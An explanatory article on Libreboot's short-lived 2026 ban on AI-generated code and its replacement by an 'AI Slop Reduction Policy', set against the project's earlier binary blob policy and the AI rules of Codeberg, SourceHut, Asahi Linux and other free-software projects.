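# Libreboot's "AI Slop Reduction Policy" and the dispute over AI-generated code in free software

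## Libreboot, the projects it builds on, and AI-generated code

Libreboot is a free replacement for the firmware that starts a computer. In November 2026 its founder, Leah Rowe, replaced the project's month-old total ban on AI in its development with an "AI Slop Reduction Policy". Under this policy, the project still opposes AI-generated code but accepts some of it.

AI-generated code is code written wholly or mostly by a large language model (LLM), an AI system that writes text and code in response to instructions. Critics use "AI slop" to mean low-quality AI output, but Libreboot applies the term to AI-generated code in general. According to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026), Rowe came to see the ban as unrealistic, chiefly because Libreboot depends on other projects that already accept AI-assisted contributions. Libreboot's developers write only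 a small part of what its users install.

### From power-on to the operating system

Firmware is the low-level software that runs a piece of hardware. Disks and wireless cards have their own, but Libreboot replaces the firmware on a computer's mainboard, which prepares the hardware and then starts the operating system. Most people know this firmware as the BIOS or UEFI, and have seen its startup screen with the maker's logo and a line about pressing F2 for setup. It is stored in a small flash chip, separate from the disk. The manual of GNU Boot, a free firmware project that split off from Libreboot in 2023, gives three reasons a computer needs it. An operating system needs working memory, which the computer doesn't have at power-on. The operating system is also stored on a disk, so another program has to copy the first part of it into memory. And some components can't be detected automatically,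 so the firmware has to tell the operating system which drivers to load for them.

Free software is software whose source code users may study, change and share. Nearly all computers come with proprietary firmware, which gives users none of those rights. The GNU Boot manual warns that firmware can tamper with the operating system because it loads it, and that part of the firmware usually keeps running afterwards. Without the source code, users have a much harder time finding malicious code and can never be sure that none is left. The manual's example is CompuTrace, an anti-theft feature that many manufacturers shipped and that GNU Boot's maintainers class as malware. The manual also describes problems that don't depend on malicious code. Manufacturers decide when to release updates and rarely release any for models they no longer sell, and some firmware refuses to start a machine after its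 owner has swapped a component.

### How Libreboot is made

Coreboot, a free firmware project that began in 1999 as LinuxBIOS, sets up the processor, memory controller and other components. It then jumps to a separate program called a payload, according to the description in Libreboot's code repository. The payload finds the operating system and starts it. GRUB, one such payload, is a bootloader that can read most disk formats and start Linux directly. SeaBIOS provides the BIOS interface that older systems use, and EDK2 provides UEFI, the interface of most current PCs.

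For years Rowe would not ship EDK2, also known by the name of its parent project, Tianocore. In a history written for Libreboot's tenth anniversary, Rowe (2023) dismissed it as bloated and over-engineered. Rowe (2026) explained in *Libreboot 26.10 “Ominous Olive” released! With full UEFI support* that by the autumn of 2026 EDK2 was Libreboot's default payload, with GRUB and SeaBIOS running inside it for people used to the old arrangement. This change also allowed Libreboot to start Microsoft Windows. The next release removed the GRUB payload, according to Linuxiac's *Libreboot 26.11 Released with Full UEFI Support, Drops GRUB Payload* (2026).

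Anyone can combine coreboot with a payload, but coreboot's developers build it for other developers, and a mistake can leave a machine that won't start. Libreboot's contribution is to do the assembly. Its build system, lbmk (short for "libreboot-make"), downloads the source code of coreboot, the payloads and various tools, applies patches and the configuration for each mainboard, and compiles an image ready for the flash chip. Rowe calls Libreboot a "coreboot distribution" and likens it to Debian, which builds programs from all over the internet into one installable system.

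Libreboot is a much smaller project than coreboot, which it builds on. In December 2023 its build system, lbmk, had 12 scripts totalling about 1,800 lines of shell, plus roughly a thousand lines of C and Python. Rowe was proud of its small size, having scrapped an earlier rewrite of nearly 14,000 lines of shell that never reliably built an image. Coreboot's version 26.09 alone included 1,251 changes from 112 developers, 28 of them newcomers, according to OpenNET's *Выпуск Coreboot 26.09, открытой альтернативы проприетарным прошивкам* (2026), a Russian report on the release.

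Libreboot's upstreams, the projects whose code it incorporates, include coreboot and EDK2, and the October release added more. It imported the configurations of 233 Chromebook models from MrChromebox, another coreboot distribution, using a script that Rowe wrote. For some older AMD server boards, it switched to a fork of coreboot (a separately maintained copy of its code) from a group called 15h.org. Rowe stressed that Libreboot was not forking MrChromebox and would stay as close to it as possible. The same release notes named the new anti-AI policy as the most important change. The policy bans AI from Libreboot's own development but does not bind the upstream developers whose code the release added.

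### How a change gets in

Programmers submit changes to a free software project as patches, which list the lines to remove and add. The project's maintainers review each patch and ask for corrections, reject it or merge it into the main code. To contribute to Libreboot, a programmer makes a personal copy of its repository on the hosting site Codeberg, edits the copy and opens a pull request, which notifies the maintainers by email. Libreboot's instructions also allow patches by email or chat and let contributors sign with a placeholder name to protect their privacy. The maintainers check that the work carries a free licence.

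Coreboot's procedure is more formal. In one review record, an automatic build system verified a 17-line addition to the documentation on contribution rules, reviewer Matt DeVillier approved it, and Martin Roth merged it. Coreboot relies on the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a signed statement by contributors that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The added text makes contributors responsible for the accuracy of that statement.

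None of these steps shows how the code was written. A reviewer can judge whether the code works and is clear, but learns that an LLM wrote it only if the contributor says so or the style reveals it. This is manageable for a patch sent directly to Libreboot, since a maintainer can ask questions and reject it. Bug reports are more awkward because users often attach a suggested fix. If an LLM wrote that fix, the maintainer will have seen it before writing a different one.

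Upstream code is different because Libreboot's maintainers did not review it. Coreboot accepts AI-generated contributions, so Libreboot already distributes firmware that contains them, as Linuxiac notes. The Linux kernel and EDK2 also accept such code, according to OpenNET's report on the November decision, *Проект Libreboot отменил полный запрет на код, созданный при помощи AI* (2026). If Rowe wants to remove a particular change, Libreboot can carry a patch that reverses it. To keep out all AI-generated changes, Libreboot would have to maintain forks of coreboot and EDK2, which the project says it lacks the resources to do.

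The GNU Boot manual, whose maintainers have no stake in the AI question, gives good reason to believe that. According to the manual, a distribution that modifies upstream code without sending the modifications back has to maintain each one, and sometimes rewrite it, as the upstream code changes. The work grows with the number and size of the modifications and with the pace of upstream development. Coreboot has more than a thousand changes per release, and Libreboot has only ever had a few people running it.

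### The precedent: binary blobs

Libreboot had retreated from a total ban once before, on binary blobs. A binary blob is software supplied only in machine-readable form, without source code. Coreboot is mostly free software, but on many mainboards it needs blobs from the manufacturer, for instance to set up the memory. The first Libreboot release, in December 2013, contained none. That year the Free Software Foundation (FSF), the campaigning body behind the GNU project, had approached Rowe and offered to promote Rowe's computer business if it followed the foundation's rules, which exclude blobs entirely. Rowe agreed with those rules at the time. As a result, Libreboot could support only a small subset of coreboot's boards, about 15 by 2016.

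Rowe changed practice because of a customer's order for a ThinkPad X230 laptop, which Rowe was preparing in December 2020. Coreboot could start the laptop with free code apart from two items: microcode updates, which are the manufacturer's corrections to the processor's built-in instructions, and firmware for the Intel Management Engine, a separate processor inside Intel machines with access to their memory. By then, a tool called me_cleaner could cut that firmware down to little more than its start-up code, and Rowe found the result acceptable. Rowe started a separate project, osboot, to try out a looser rule. Rowe found that its users saw hardly any difference from Libreboot except the longer list of supported machines, and merged the two projects in November 2022.

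The looser rule came with the merger. *Binary Blob Reduction Policy* (Rowe, 2022) states it as "If free software can be used, it should be used." Where coreboot has free code for a job, Libreboot uses it, even if the manufacturer's blob works better. Where no free code exists, or where it is too broken to use, Libreboot permits the blob and tells users about it. For example, on computers with Intel's Haswell processors, Libreboot used Intel's blob to set up the memory until the coreboot developer Angel Pons wrote a free replacement. Libreboot switched to the replacement even though it had bugs and did not support error-correcting memory. On the ThinkPad T480, Libreboot used a blob for graphics because coreboot's free code did not work there as of November 2024.

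On many newer boards, coreboot does little besides run blobs such as Intel's Firmware Support Package. Such a board would still qualify under Rowe's policy, because at least the payload would be free. "Some freedom is better than none", according to the policy. The policy also rests on a prediction that supporting more machines will bring coreboot more users, some of whom will become developers and replace more blobs.

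The GNU project's first objection was to the name. GNU Boot argues on its website that people should call a program "free" or "libre" only when all of it is free, and that Libreboot misled the community by adding nonfree code while keeping "Libre" in its name. Supporting more laptops does not answer that objection. GNU's supporters say they repeatedly tried to keep working with Libreboot's developers, then began to maintain their own version. They announced it as Libreboot at the FSF's annual conference in March 2023. Rowe regarded this as an attempt to take over the project and asked the company hosting the new site to act. The company gave the fork's developers two weeks to rename it, and it eventually became GNU Boot.

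In July 2023, Rowe built an unofficial release to GNU Boot's specifications, as a gift, and received a cease-and-desist email over the use of the name, according to Slashdot's *Libreboot Creator Says After Coding a Fork for 'GNU Boot Project'* (2023). Rowe renamed it "non-GeNUine Boot". In October 2023, Rowe founded Canoeboot, a strict edition of Libreboot that keeps the rule Libreboot had before November 2022. Canoeboot leaves out even microcode updates, although Rowe warns users in *Binary Blob Extermination Policy* (2025) that some ThinkPads can crash under heavy load without them. Rowe has openly said that the motive was partly to outdo GNU Boot and partly to show what Libreboot would have become under the old rule.

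The looser rule widened Libreboot's hardware support, since the old one would have excluded the X230 and many machines after it. Libreboot supports 233 Chromebooks, though Rowe had tested only one type at release and offered all 233 only as source code, which users had to build themselves. The GNU Boot manual lists fewer than forty supported computers, several of them the same old ThinkPads under different resellers' names, and as of May 2026 the project had made no official release. Slashdot's *FSF Sponsors 'GNU Boot', a Libre, Ethical Replacement for Nonfree BIOS* (2026) reported that the FSF took GNU Boot into its fiscal sponsorship programme in October 2026. Rowe also credits Libreboot's policy with bringing in more coreboot users, without giving a count. But the policy was not the only thing that changed. Rowe estimates that Libreboot got about five times the usual amount of work in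 2023, much of it out of determination to beat the FSF's fork.

The strict projects have also had to decide which proprietary firmware to accept. Since June 2025, Canoeboot has supported computers that cannot start without some Management Engine code, and GNU Boot's maintainers fault it for this. But they acknowledge in their own manual that proprietary firmware handles the keyboard on the laptops GNU Boot supports. They call this "extremely problematic" and have no solution for it.

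A strict edition for people who object to AI-generated code would be far harder to produce than Canoeboot was. Coreboot keeps almost all its blobs in separate repositories, and Canoeboot's scripts delete the files on a list. Rowe made the first Canoeboot release in two days and could update it within hours of each new Libreboot release. AI-generated code, by contrast, is ordinary source code in the same files as handwritten code, and later changes build on it. If its author didn't disclose using an LLM, the code can't be listed for deletion. In 2016, Rowe considered maintaining a cleaned copy of coreboot for the GNU project but decided against it because it meant overseeing too many upstream patches. Keeping AI-generated code out of Libreboot would require such a copy and someone to judge the origin of every patch added to it.

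## What Libreboot decided in October and November 2026

### The October ban

Libreboot 26.10, released on 15 October 2026, added a file called AGENTS.md to the build system, lbmk. In it, Rowe prohibited any use of AI in preparing changes, according to OpenNET's *Выпуск загрузочной прошивки Libreboot 26.10 с добавлением поддержки 239 устройств* (2026). Rowe announced the "strongly anti-AI policy" in the release notes, ahead of the new hardware. AGENTS.md is a standard format for instructing coding agents, which are AI programs that read a project's files, edit them and run commands for a programmer. The file gives an agent the build commands, tests and style rules. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the format, according to the AGENTS.md website. Coreboot 26.09, released a few weeks before Libreboot 26.10, had added a file of the same name with rules for AI tools that comment on patches.

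A coding agent working in a copy of lbmk would normally load the file before starting a task, so its user would soon encounter the ban. Someone who described a bug to a chatbot in a browser and pasted the answer into a patch would get no warning. Libreboot depended on the contributor's honesty in both cases.

OpenNET gives three reasons for the ban: the infrastructure behind AI is economically unsustainable, a small group of people controls the technology, and the tools harm the programmers who use them. Rowe believes AI dulls people's minds and takes away their professional skills until even talented specialists become dependent, incompetent consumers.

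These are all objections to using AI, and they would apply even if the resulting code were flawless. A programmer who had an LLM write a perfect patch would still have relied on a technology that few people control and missed the practice of writing the patch. The main argument for dropping the ban, by contrast, concerns the code that Libreboot ships.

Rowe's notes for Libreboot 26.10 announce the ban, and Linuxiac's *Libreboot 26.10 Adds UEFI Support, Expands Hardware Compatibility* (2026) covered that release on the same day. Linuxiac's November article nevertheless attributes the ban to 26.11. Version 26.10 came ahead of schedule, as OpenNET was still reporting in late September that the next Libreboot was due in the summer of 2027.

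### The reversal

On 21 November, 37 days after the release, OpenNET reported that Libreboot had revised the rule. Rowe explained the decision in an essay on the project's website, filed under "clankers", a slang insult for robots. According to Ježek's article on the Czech site Root.cz, *Libreboot po měsíci končí s anti-AI politikou, FFmpeg 9.1 s řadou vylepšení*, Rowe still believed in the anti-AI policy but had concluded that it would need many exceptions. Rowe did not intend to enforce it, did not think enforcement was possible, and removed the ban to avoid being a hypocrite.

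The essay that relaxed the rule made more complaints about AI than OpenNET had reported in October. Rowe repeated the charge that AI makes programmers worse and added that most AI-generated patches are poor, so maintainers burn out checking them. Rowe also complained about scrapers, programs that collect material from websites for AI companies, though Libreboot's rules on patches cannot affect their traffic. According to the essay, scrapers pose as ordinary visitors, ignore robots.txt (the file in which a site tells automated visitors what to leave alone) and send so much traffic that it amounts to an attack. OpenNET added that on the previous day bots had contacted its own server from more than a million addresses, each sending a few dozen requests at most, too few for a limit on each address to stop them.

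The first commenter under OpenNET's report didn't care about the news, having no machine that could run Libreboot, and supposed that most people had thrown theirs out years ago. Someone complained in reply that programmers overload new machines with bloated code. The first commenter's view of Libreboot was outdated, because the October release had imported support for Chromebook models with the most recent Intel and AMD processors. Ježek covered the reversal in one paragraph, between items on a new version of the video software FFmpeg and sensor drivers for Asus and ASRock mainboards.

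### What the new policy accepts

The name "AI Slop Reduction Policy" echoes the Binary Blob Reduction Policy of 2022. In both policies, Rowe kept the aim but gave up the absolute rule. According to Linuxiac, Libreboot will reduce AI-generated code by selectively reverting patches (undoing their changes), rewriting code and other measures. Libreboot does not promise to remove all AI-generated code.

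According to OpenNET, Libreboot's developers still oppose the use of AI, but they may accept useful code that they suspect AI produced if certain conditions are met.

One set of conditions covers reverse engineering, which means finding out what a blob does so that someone can write a free replacement. Rowe considers AI justified here if it greatly speeds up the work and a developer who understands the subject controls the whole process.

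Libreboot will also accept AI-assisted changes from trusted professionals if they take responsibility for the code, understand every line of it and use AI for work that would be too much for one person. Rowe's example is Arthur Heymans, who had a long record in firmware before using AI to port coreboot to an old laptop, the ThinkPad X61. In *Porting the ThinkPad x61 to coreboot*, Heymans (2026) recalls getting a ThinkPad X60 more than ten years ago and wanting to run Libreboot on it. Heymans later became a coreboot contributor, which led to a job at the firmware company 9elements.

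The essay's most general reason is that free code written with AI is better than having only proprietary blobs, which may also contain AI-generated code. If the code is open and works as intended, Rowe considers its origin less important than the freedom it gives users. For this reason, Libreboot recommends ReBIOS, a free module that lets UEFI computers start older operating systems, although its developers used AI for nearly every change. Other new code would replace one of Intel's blobs on Kaby Lake processors, and Rowe plans to include it if it is good enough. Rowe suspects that its developers used AI but has no confirmation.

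These grounds are hard to reconcile, because some concern the code and others the person who wrote it. ReBIOS qualifies on its results, since its maintainers look after it well and fix reported bugs quickly. The Kaby Lake code will qualify or fail on its quality, whether or not AI had a part in it. In Heymans's case, Libreboot judges the person. Conditions on the person, such as having understood every line, make sense for maintenance, because code that works today may break when coreboot changes, and someone then has to understand it well enough to repair it. They are harder to explain if origin is secondary once free code works. Neither OpenNET nor Linuxiac reports what Libreboot would do with working free code from a stranger who couldn't explain it.

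Their accounts also don't fully settle whether ordinary contributors may now send AI-assisted patches. Ježek's report suggests that they may, since Rowe has removed the ban and won't enforce the old policy. OpenNET mentions trusted professionals but no general invitation to anyone else. Most likely, suspected AI use no longer rules out a useful patch, but newcomers have no assurance that their patches will be accepted. The maintainers would then decide case by case.

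Trust is an awkward condition for Libreboot because it lets people contribute under a placeholder name. A pseudonymous contributor can build a record over many patches, but someone who sends a single fix can't. First-time contributors made up a quarter of the developers who worked on coreboot 26.09. Newcomers who used AI also have a reason not to mention it, because doing so would raise questions about trust. They had an even stronger reason under the October ban, when admitting AI use meant admitting to breaking the rules.

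The blob policy is easier to apply than the AI policy because a maintainer can check whether working free code exists for any component. An equivalent rule for AI would be that if handwritten code can do the job, Libreboot must use it. Neither OpenNET nor Linuxiac reports such a rule, and much depends on the maintainers' judgement.

### The thinkpad_acpi revert

Linuxiac describes one removal Libreboot made under the new policy. It involved thinkpad_acpi, a Linux kernel driver for features specific to ThinkPad laptops, such as special keys, wireless switches and battery charge thresholds, which slow ageing by stopping the battery from charging beyond, say, 80 per cent. For much of this work, the driver calls routines that the firmware provides through ACPI, the standard interface through which firmware describes a computer's hardware to the operating system. Lenovo's firmware includes these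 routines, but free firmware has to provide its own versions before all the driver's features can work.

Libreboot adopted support for the driver from an upstream project. The new code let the operating system set charge thresholds automatically, but it caused problems with Bluetooth and with WWAN, the modem that connects a laptop to a mobile phone network. A fix then appeared, but it was AI-generated, so Libreboot reverted its support for the driver altogether.

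Instead of reverting the support, Libreboot could have accepted the AI-generated fix, kept the feature without it and lived with the wireless problems, or written its own fix. Writing its own would have taken time, and a maintainer who had already seen the AI-generated version would have had trouble writing an independent one. Reverting the support removed both the wireless problems and the need for a fix. Linuxiac attributes only the fix to AI, so Libreboot may have discarded a human-written feature because the fix for it was AI-generated.

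ThinkPad users lost the automatic setting of charge thresholds. They can still set them by hand with ectool, a command-line program that communicates with the embedded controller, the chip that manages the keyboard and battery. This is a minor inconvenience for people used to the command line, but others may have to go without the feature, even though Rowe promises in the 26.10 release notes that the firmware will be easy for non-technical users.

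Rowe probably treated the thinkpad_acpi fix differently from the Kaby Lake work because reverting it did not bring back any proprietary code. Users lost a convenience, whereas rejecting the Kaby Lake code would leave them with Intel's blob. If Rowe applies that distinction consistently, Libreboot will accept AI-generated code most readily where it replaces a blob and reject it where the loss is small. This is an inference from two cases, and the details of the revert come only from Linuxiac.

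OpenNET and Linuxiac together name four pieces of work. Rowe approves of the X61 port and ReBIOS, intends to accept the Kaby Lake code if it is good enough, and removed the thinkpad_acpi support. Libreboot has to maintain that revert for as long as the upstream project keeps the feature.

### Whether dependence on upstream defeats a ban

Rowe's main argument for the new policy is that Libreboot would have to fork its upstream projects to keep out their AI-generated code, and it lacks the resources to maintain those forks. Forking would also go against how the project works. Libreboot stresses in its README that it is not a fork of coreboot and that it periodically moves to coreboot's latest version with as few patches as possible. The essay also names the Linux kernel among the projects that Libreboot depends on. But Libreboot's firmware starts Linux and does not contain it, so Libreboot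 could remove AI-generated code from its firmware without changing the kernel.

A rough calculation supports Rowe on the forks. Coreboot 26.09 contained 1,251 changes. If a maintainer spent 15 minutes on each, enough to read a short patch and its discussion but not to test anything, screening the release would take about 313 hours, or nearly eight 40-hour weeks. Coreboot publishes a release about every three months, so screening releases of this size would take about 1,250 hours a year, or 60 per cent of a full-time job. At five minutes per change it would still take more than 400 hours a year, and at half an hour it would take about 2,500.

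Screening work would pile up between releases. Libreboot 26.10 used coreboot's code as of 18 September 2026, according to OpenNET, and the previous Libreboot release was 26.01. If coreboot's other releases during those months were about as large as 26.09, Libreboot took in about 3,750 changes at once. Screening them would have taken about 940 hours of work, and only a few people run the project.

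The 15-minute figure is an assumption. The totals may be too high because many coreboot changes never reach a Libreboot machine. Version 26.09, for example, added support for an NVIDIA board and experimental support for AMD's Turin server processors. A build for a ThinkPad leaves that code out, so a maintainer could skip checking it. The totals may also be too low because they exclude EDK2 and the separate versions of coreboot that Libreboot takes from MrChromebox and 15h.org. They cover only the search for AI-generated changes, and someone would have to remove or rewrite each one found and then maintain the difference.

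A maintainer could save time by asking developers whether they used AI. Writing to all 112 developers of coreboot 26.09 would take about 19 hours at ten minutes each, though the result would depend on how many answered honestly. Labels would be quicker, because a script could find every change marked as AI-assisted. The Linux kernel required such labels until October. Posch (2026) reported the change in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* on the day Libreboot announced its ban.

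So Rowe is right that Libreboot can't promise firmware free of AI-generated code. But banning AI in patches sent directly to Libreboot would require no forks. Asahi Linux, a project that brings Linux to Apple's newer Macs, forbids the use of LLMs in any contribution. It gives one warning for material use and then excludes the offender permanently. Asahi Linux depends on the Linux kernel at least as heavily as Libreboot depends on coreboot, and the kernel accepts AI-assisted code.

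*Which Linux distros have banned AI code?* (Gloor, 2026) lists the few open-source operating systems whose maintainers try to keep out LLM-assisted contributions. Gloor added Pop!_OS on 30 November, nine days after OpenNET reported Libreboot's reversal. The Linux distributions on the list all ship the Linux kernel, so their bans can only cover their own contributors' work.

As OpenNET described it, the October ban was also of this kind. It covered the preparation of changes to Libreboot, with no promise about the code in coreboot, so the argument about forks does not refute it.

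The remaining charge, hypocrisy, has some force. Under the October rule, Libreboot could reject a contributor's AI-assisted patch and later import the same patch from coreboot. Contributors could get around the ban by submitting their work to coreboot first. If the purpose was to keep AI-generated code out of Libreboot's firmware, this would make the ban nearly pointless. But the reasons OpenNET reported in October were about programmers' skills and the companies behind AI. A programmer who writes a Libreboot patch by hand still gets the practice and avoids relying on those companies, whatever coreboot's developers do. A project can hold its own contributors to a stricter standard than the projects it imports code from without hypocrisy, as long as it is open about the difference.

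The exceptions are a better reason for dropping the ban. Rowe wanted to use the Kaby Lake code, was recommending ReBIOS and considered Heymans's work a good use of AI. If Libreboot had exempted all of these, the ban would have applied mainly to weaker patches, many of which the maintainers could reject on quality alone. The ban would still have discouraged some people from sending such patches, but neither OpenNET nor Linuxiac reports how many Libreboot receives, so it is unclear whether this would save the maintainers much time.

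### Whether one small project should refuse alone

According to OpenNET, Rowe also argues in the essay that resisting the spread of AI would take a mass refusal of AI-generated code, with large projects such as the Linux kernel promoting it. Since this isn't happening, Rowe decided to stop trying to change the world alone and pursue the more modest aim of reducing AI slop.

Rowe is right about the kernel. In July 2026, during a dispute over Sashiko, a set of AI code-review tools, Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, declared that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects". He called AI a tool, and "clearly a useful one" (Ferreira, 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*). Posch reported that by October the kernel's developers were using Meta's AI to review code. A small firmware project like Libreboot has little chance of changing their minds.

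But Libreboot was not quite alone. Besides Asahi Linux and the projects on Gloor's list, it had the support of Codeberg, which hosts its code. Codeberg's members voted 358 to 144 in July 2026 to ban AI-coded projects, according to Holwerda (2026), in *Codeberg’s programmer user base overwhelmingly votes to ban slopcoded projects*. All of these have far less influence than the kernel, so they don't amount to the mass refusal Rowe had in mind, but they do show that some communities think refusing is worthwhile even without one.

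The strength of Rowe's argument depends on what the refusal is meant to achieve. If the aim is to weaken AI companies or change how the software industry works, one small project makes almost no difference. It gives up useful patches and gets nothing in return unless many others do the same. Each project therefore has a reason to wait for the rest, and a joint refusal may never begin even if most projects would welcome it. This collective action problem explains why Libreboot might give up, but it doesn't show that a joint refusal would be a mistake.

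Avoiding AI has other benefits that don't depend on what Linux does. It protects a project's own contributors if using AI weakens programmers, and discouraging AI-generated patches saves its maintainers' time if those patches waste it. Rowe's argument therefore answers two of the three reasons that OpenNET reported for the October ban, the AI industry's economics and the concentration of control. It does not answer the third, that AI makes programmers worse, which Rowe repeated in the November essay.

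Libreboot's old ban on blobs had this kind of benefit. Manufacturers kept shipping proprietary firmware, but Libreboot's users got firmware without blobs.

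## The case for refusing AI-generated code

### Codeberg's two votes

Libreboot keeps its code on Codeberg, a hosting site run by a non-profit association in Germany. In July 2026 the association's members voted on two motions about LLMs. The first was a promise never to train AI models on the code or data that Codeberg hosts. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) remarked that Codeberg was never likely to do so. But the motion also called such technologies "incompatible with responsibly creating and maintaining free & open source software".

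The second motion, which changed the terms of use, was more controversial. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026), a post on Codeberg's blog, reports that it passed with 358 votes for, 144 against and 14 abstentions, on a turnout of about half the active members. Excluding abstentions, 71 per cent of voters supported it, but they made up only about a third of the active membership.

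Codeberg's new clause bans projects whose code is mostly written by generative AI, such as Claude or OpenAI Codex. The stated reasons are that such projects have an unclear copyright status and few safeguards against harmful code. Borisov notes in *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI* that the clause makes no exception for human-reviewed code. Programmers may still use AI for a smaller part of a project. Holwerda took the vote as a sign that programmers reject AI altogether, but a reader replied that someone who uses an AI assistant every day could have voted for the clause.

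The first further reason the blog post gives is cost. Codeberg owns its servers and pays for them largely from donations. A type of drive that it bought for €700 some years ago now costs €3,700 and is often out of stock. Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues blame the AI industry's demand for hardware. In their view, the higher prices and the traffic from AI companies' crawlers are costs that the industry passes on to people who may never use its products.

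AI-written projects also take up Codeberg's resources directly. A lone programmer with an LLM can produce code as fast as a team, and then uses as much storage and testing time as one. According to the post, some projects with one developer and virtually no users consume at least as much as the largest community projects on the site. The post calls these "ghost projects" and opposes spending donations on them.

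Their last reason is the loss of collaboration. In their view, free software grows when people discover a small tool, use it and improve it together. Someone with an LLM can instead generate and publish their own version, which nobody will maintain. They say LLMs also damage trust, because people who analysed a bug by hand get accused of using an LLM, while others instruct their LLMs to hide the traces. Working together becomes harder and less rewarding, so more people generate software alone.

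Only some of these arguments call for a rule about AI. Codeberg could deal with ghost projects through quotas on storage and testing, whether or not AI wrote the code, and it has already introduced storage limits. The post doesn't estimate how much of the site's capacity AI-written projects use. The argument about collaboration does concern AI itself, because nobody else would work on a small generated program even if it took up almost no storage.

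The makers of the Helium browser removed their copies from Codeberg in August, after the platform banned LLM projects and cryptocurrency projects, according to Sudhanshu K (2026) in *Helium drops Codeberg after the platform bans LLM projects and crypto*.

### What the terms mean for Libreboot

Libreboot is almost certainly safe on Codeberg. In their post's informal guidelines, Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues say the change is unlikely to affect projects with an active community or a significant history from before LLMs. It is also unlikely to affect maintainers who accept AI-generated contributions from others, even knowingly, as long as they don't otherwise rely heavily on LLMs. Libreboot has existed since 2013 and meets all of these criteria.

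The AI-generated code in coreboot shouldn't matter either. Coreboot's source code isn't in the lbmk repository on Codeberg, which mainly holds scripts, configuration and patches, and Rowe publishes finished releases on Libreboot's own server.

ReBIOS, which Libreboot recommends, would probably break Codeberg's terms if its developers hosted it there, however well they maintain it, because they used AI for nearly every change.

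Under the guidelines, users may also no longer be welcome on Codeberg if they send LLM contributions to projects that forbid them. Anyone who sent Rowe an AI-generated patch during Libreboot's October ban therefore risked trouble with Codeberg too. Rowe lost Codeberg's backing against such patches by lifting the ban.

### SourceHut's ethical grounds

SourceHut, another host for free software, went further a month later. Its founder, Drew DeVault, announced that projects there may not use AI assistance to write code, tickets or emails. The ban applies to new projects from 10 September, and existing projects may stay if they adopt a matching rule for future work. Staff made the decision after a discussion in which, according to DeVault, the community broadly supported restrictions.

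In *Changes to SourceHut's terms of service regarding LLMs*, DeVault (2026) repeats Codeberg's practical complaints but says that the real reasons are political and ethical. DeVault argues that AI companies train their models on free software, ignore the licence conditions, charge rent for the output of a proprietary product, and give little back. DeVault also cites chardet, a programming library, as a case in which someone used an LLM to rewrite free software and escape its licence obligations.

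DeVault's biggest concern is climate change. DeVault writes that planned AI infrastructure would need about as much electricity as India, and that it either takes renewable power away from other uses or leads to new fossil-fuel plants. DeVault accepts that LLMs find real bugs, including security flaws, and that some programmers get good results from them, but replies that petrol cars are useful too and most people still want to replace them. DeVault also objects that AI companies pay workers in poor countries badly to train models, then use the models to undercut workers in rich countries, and that the profits strengthen a small group of owners.

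The figure for India covers all planned AI infrastructure. DeVault gives no separate estimate for programming, or for programming on SourceHut, and the ban can save only a tiny fraction of the total. DeVault responds that taking shorter showers achieves little, but people who run institutions can change the behavior of many others. This partly addresses Rowe's complaint about resisting alone, since a host makes rules for many projects at once, but those projects can leave, and DeVault offers to help them do so.

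DeVault judges projects that build on AI-assisted code by what their own contributors do. A kernel developer may keep a personal copy of Linux on SourceHut, and a team in charge of one part of the kernel may develop it there under a strict AI rule, despite the AI-assisted code in the rest of Linux. Linux as a whole could not move there. Libreboot would probably have qualified under the October ban despite its use of coreboot's code, but it probably doesn't now.

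SourceHut still lets programmers ask an LLM questions or have it review their work in private, provided they write the code themselves. DeVault discourages both uses.

### Asahi Linux and other bans

Asahi Linux's ban covers documentation and engineering decisions as well as code. Contributors who break it get one warning and are permanently expelled if they do it again. The project's board shares DeVault's concern about energy and water use. It also argues that an LLM cannot judge whether its output is true, so only an expert can use one safely, and an expert doesn't need it.

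That last step is weak because an expert may know exactly what a piece of code should do and still save days by not typing it. Heymans, whose ThinkPad port Rowe admires, had years of experience with coreboot and still used AI. The board also says that LLMs cannot reason or consider context, which is hard to reconcile with DeVault's admission that LLMs find real security bugs.

Gloor rechecked a list of bans on 30 November 2026. The Linux distributions on it are Gentoo, Chimera Linux, elementary OS, Pop!_OS, secureblue, aerynOS and the phone system Nura (formerly postmarketOS). FreeDOS, Haiku and Redox OS, which don't use the Linux kernel, have similar rules. NetBSD presumes that LLM output is "tainted code", but its core team can approve an exception in writing.

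Most larger projects have not gone this far. Debian's developers decided in August to let contributors use generative AI "responsibly", according to a Slashdot headline. LibreOffice tightened its rules on 24 November, three days after news of Libreboot's reversal, but the two projects ended up with similar policies. Saunders (2026), in *Updated (and more restrictive) policy for LLM usage in LibreOffice development*, emphasizes code written by people but won't reject a valuable contribution just because an LLM was involved. Saunders argues that LibreOffice can't keep out all AI influence because the libraries and even the compilers it depends on contain AI-assisted code. Rowe gave much the same reason for loosening Libreboot's rule.

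At KDE, which makes a desktop for Linux, opponents of AI may have delayed the restrictions they wanted. In September, developer Nate Graham opened a discussion of proposed limits on LLM use. Slashdot's *KDE and GNOME Developers Ponder How to Handle AI-Generated Contributions* (2026) quotes his complaint that people who disapproved of LLMs in general, mostly from outside KDE, derailed the discussion. Moderators eventually removed the thread.

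### The copyright argument

Codeberg, SourceHut and Asahi Linux all object on copyright grounds. Copyright raises two problems, one with code that an LLM has copied and one with code that it hasn't.

The first argument for refusing AI-generated code is that it may be copied. AI companies train LLMs on vast amounts of source code, much of it under copyright. This includes free software, whose authors allow copying on certain conditions, usually at least that copies keep their names. An LLM sometimes reproduces a passage from its training data almost word for word, without the author's name or the licence. If a programmer submits that passage and a project distributes it, both may unknowingly infringe the original author's copyright.

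Asahi Linux's board argues that this becomes more likely as the problem becomes more specialised. That is plausible, since few people have written code for any given undocumented chip, so the model has few examples to draw on. The board also suspects that the training data could include confidential or leaked material from Apple. The project already forbids its developers to use leaked documents, but developers could receive their contents through an LLM without anyone noticing. The board says that Asahi Linux could not afford to defend a lawsuit in the United States, and doubts that it would win one.

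Much of this applies to Libreboot. Setting up an Intel processor is highly specialised programming, and Intel keeps many of the details secret. The risk of copying is therefore probably highest in free replacements for Intel's blobs, the kind of AI-generated code Rowe most wants to accept.

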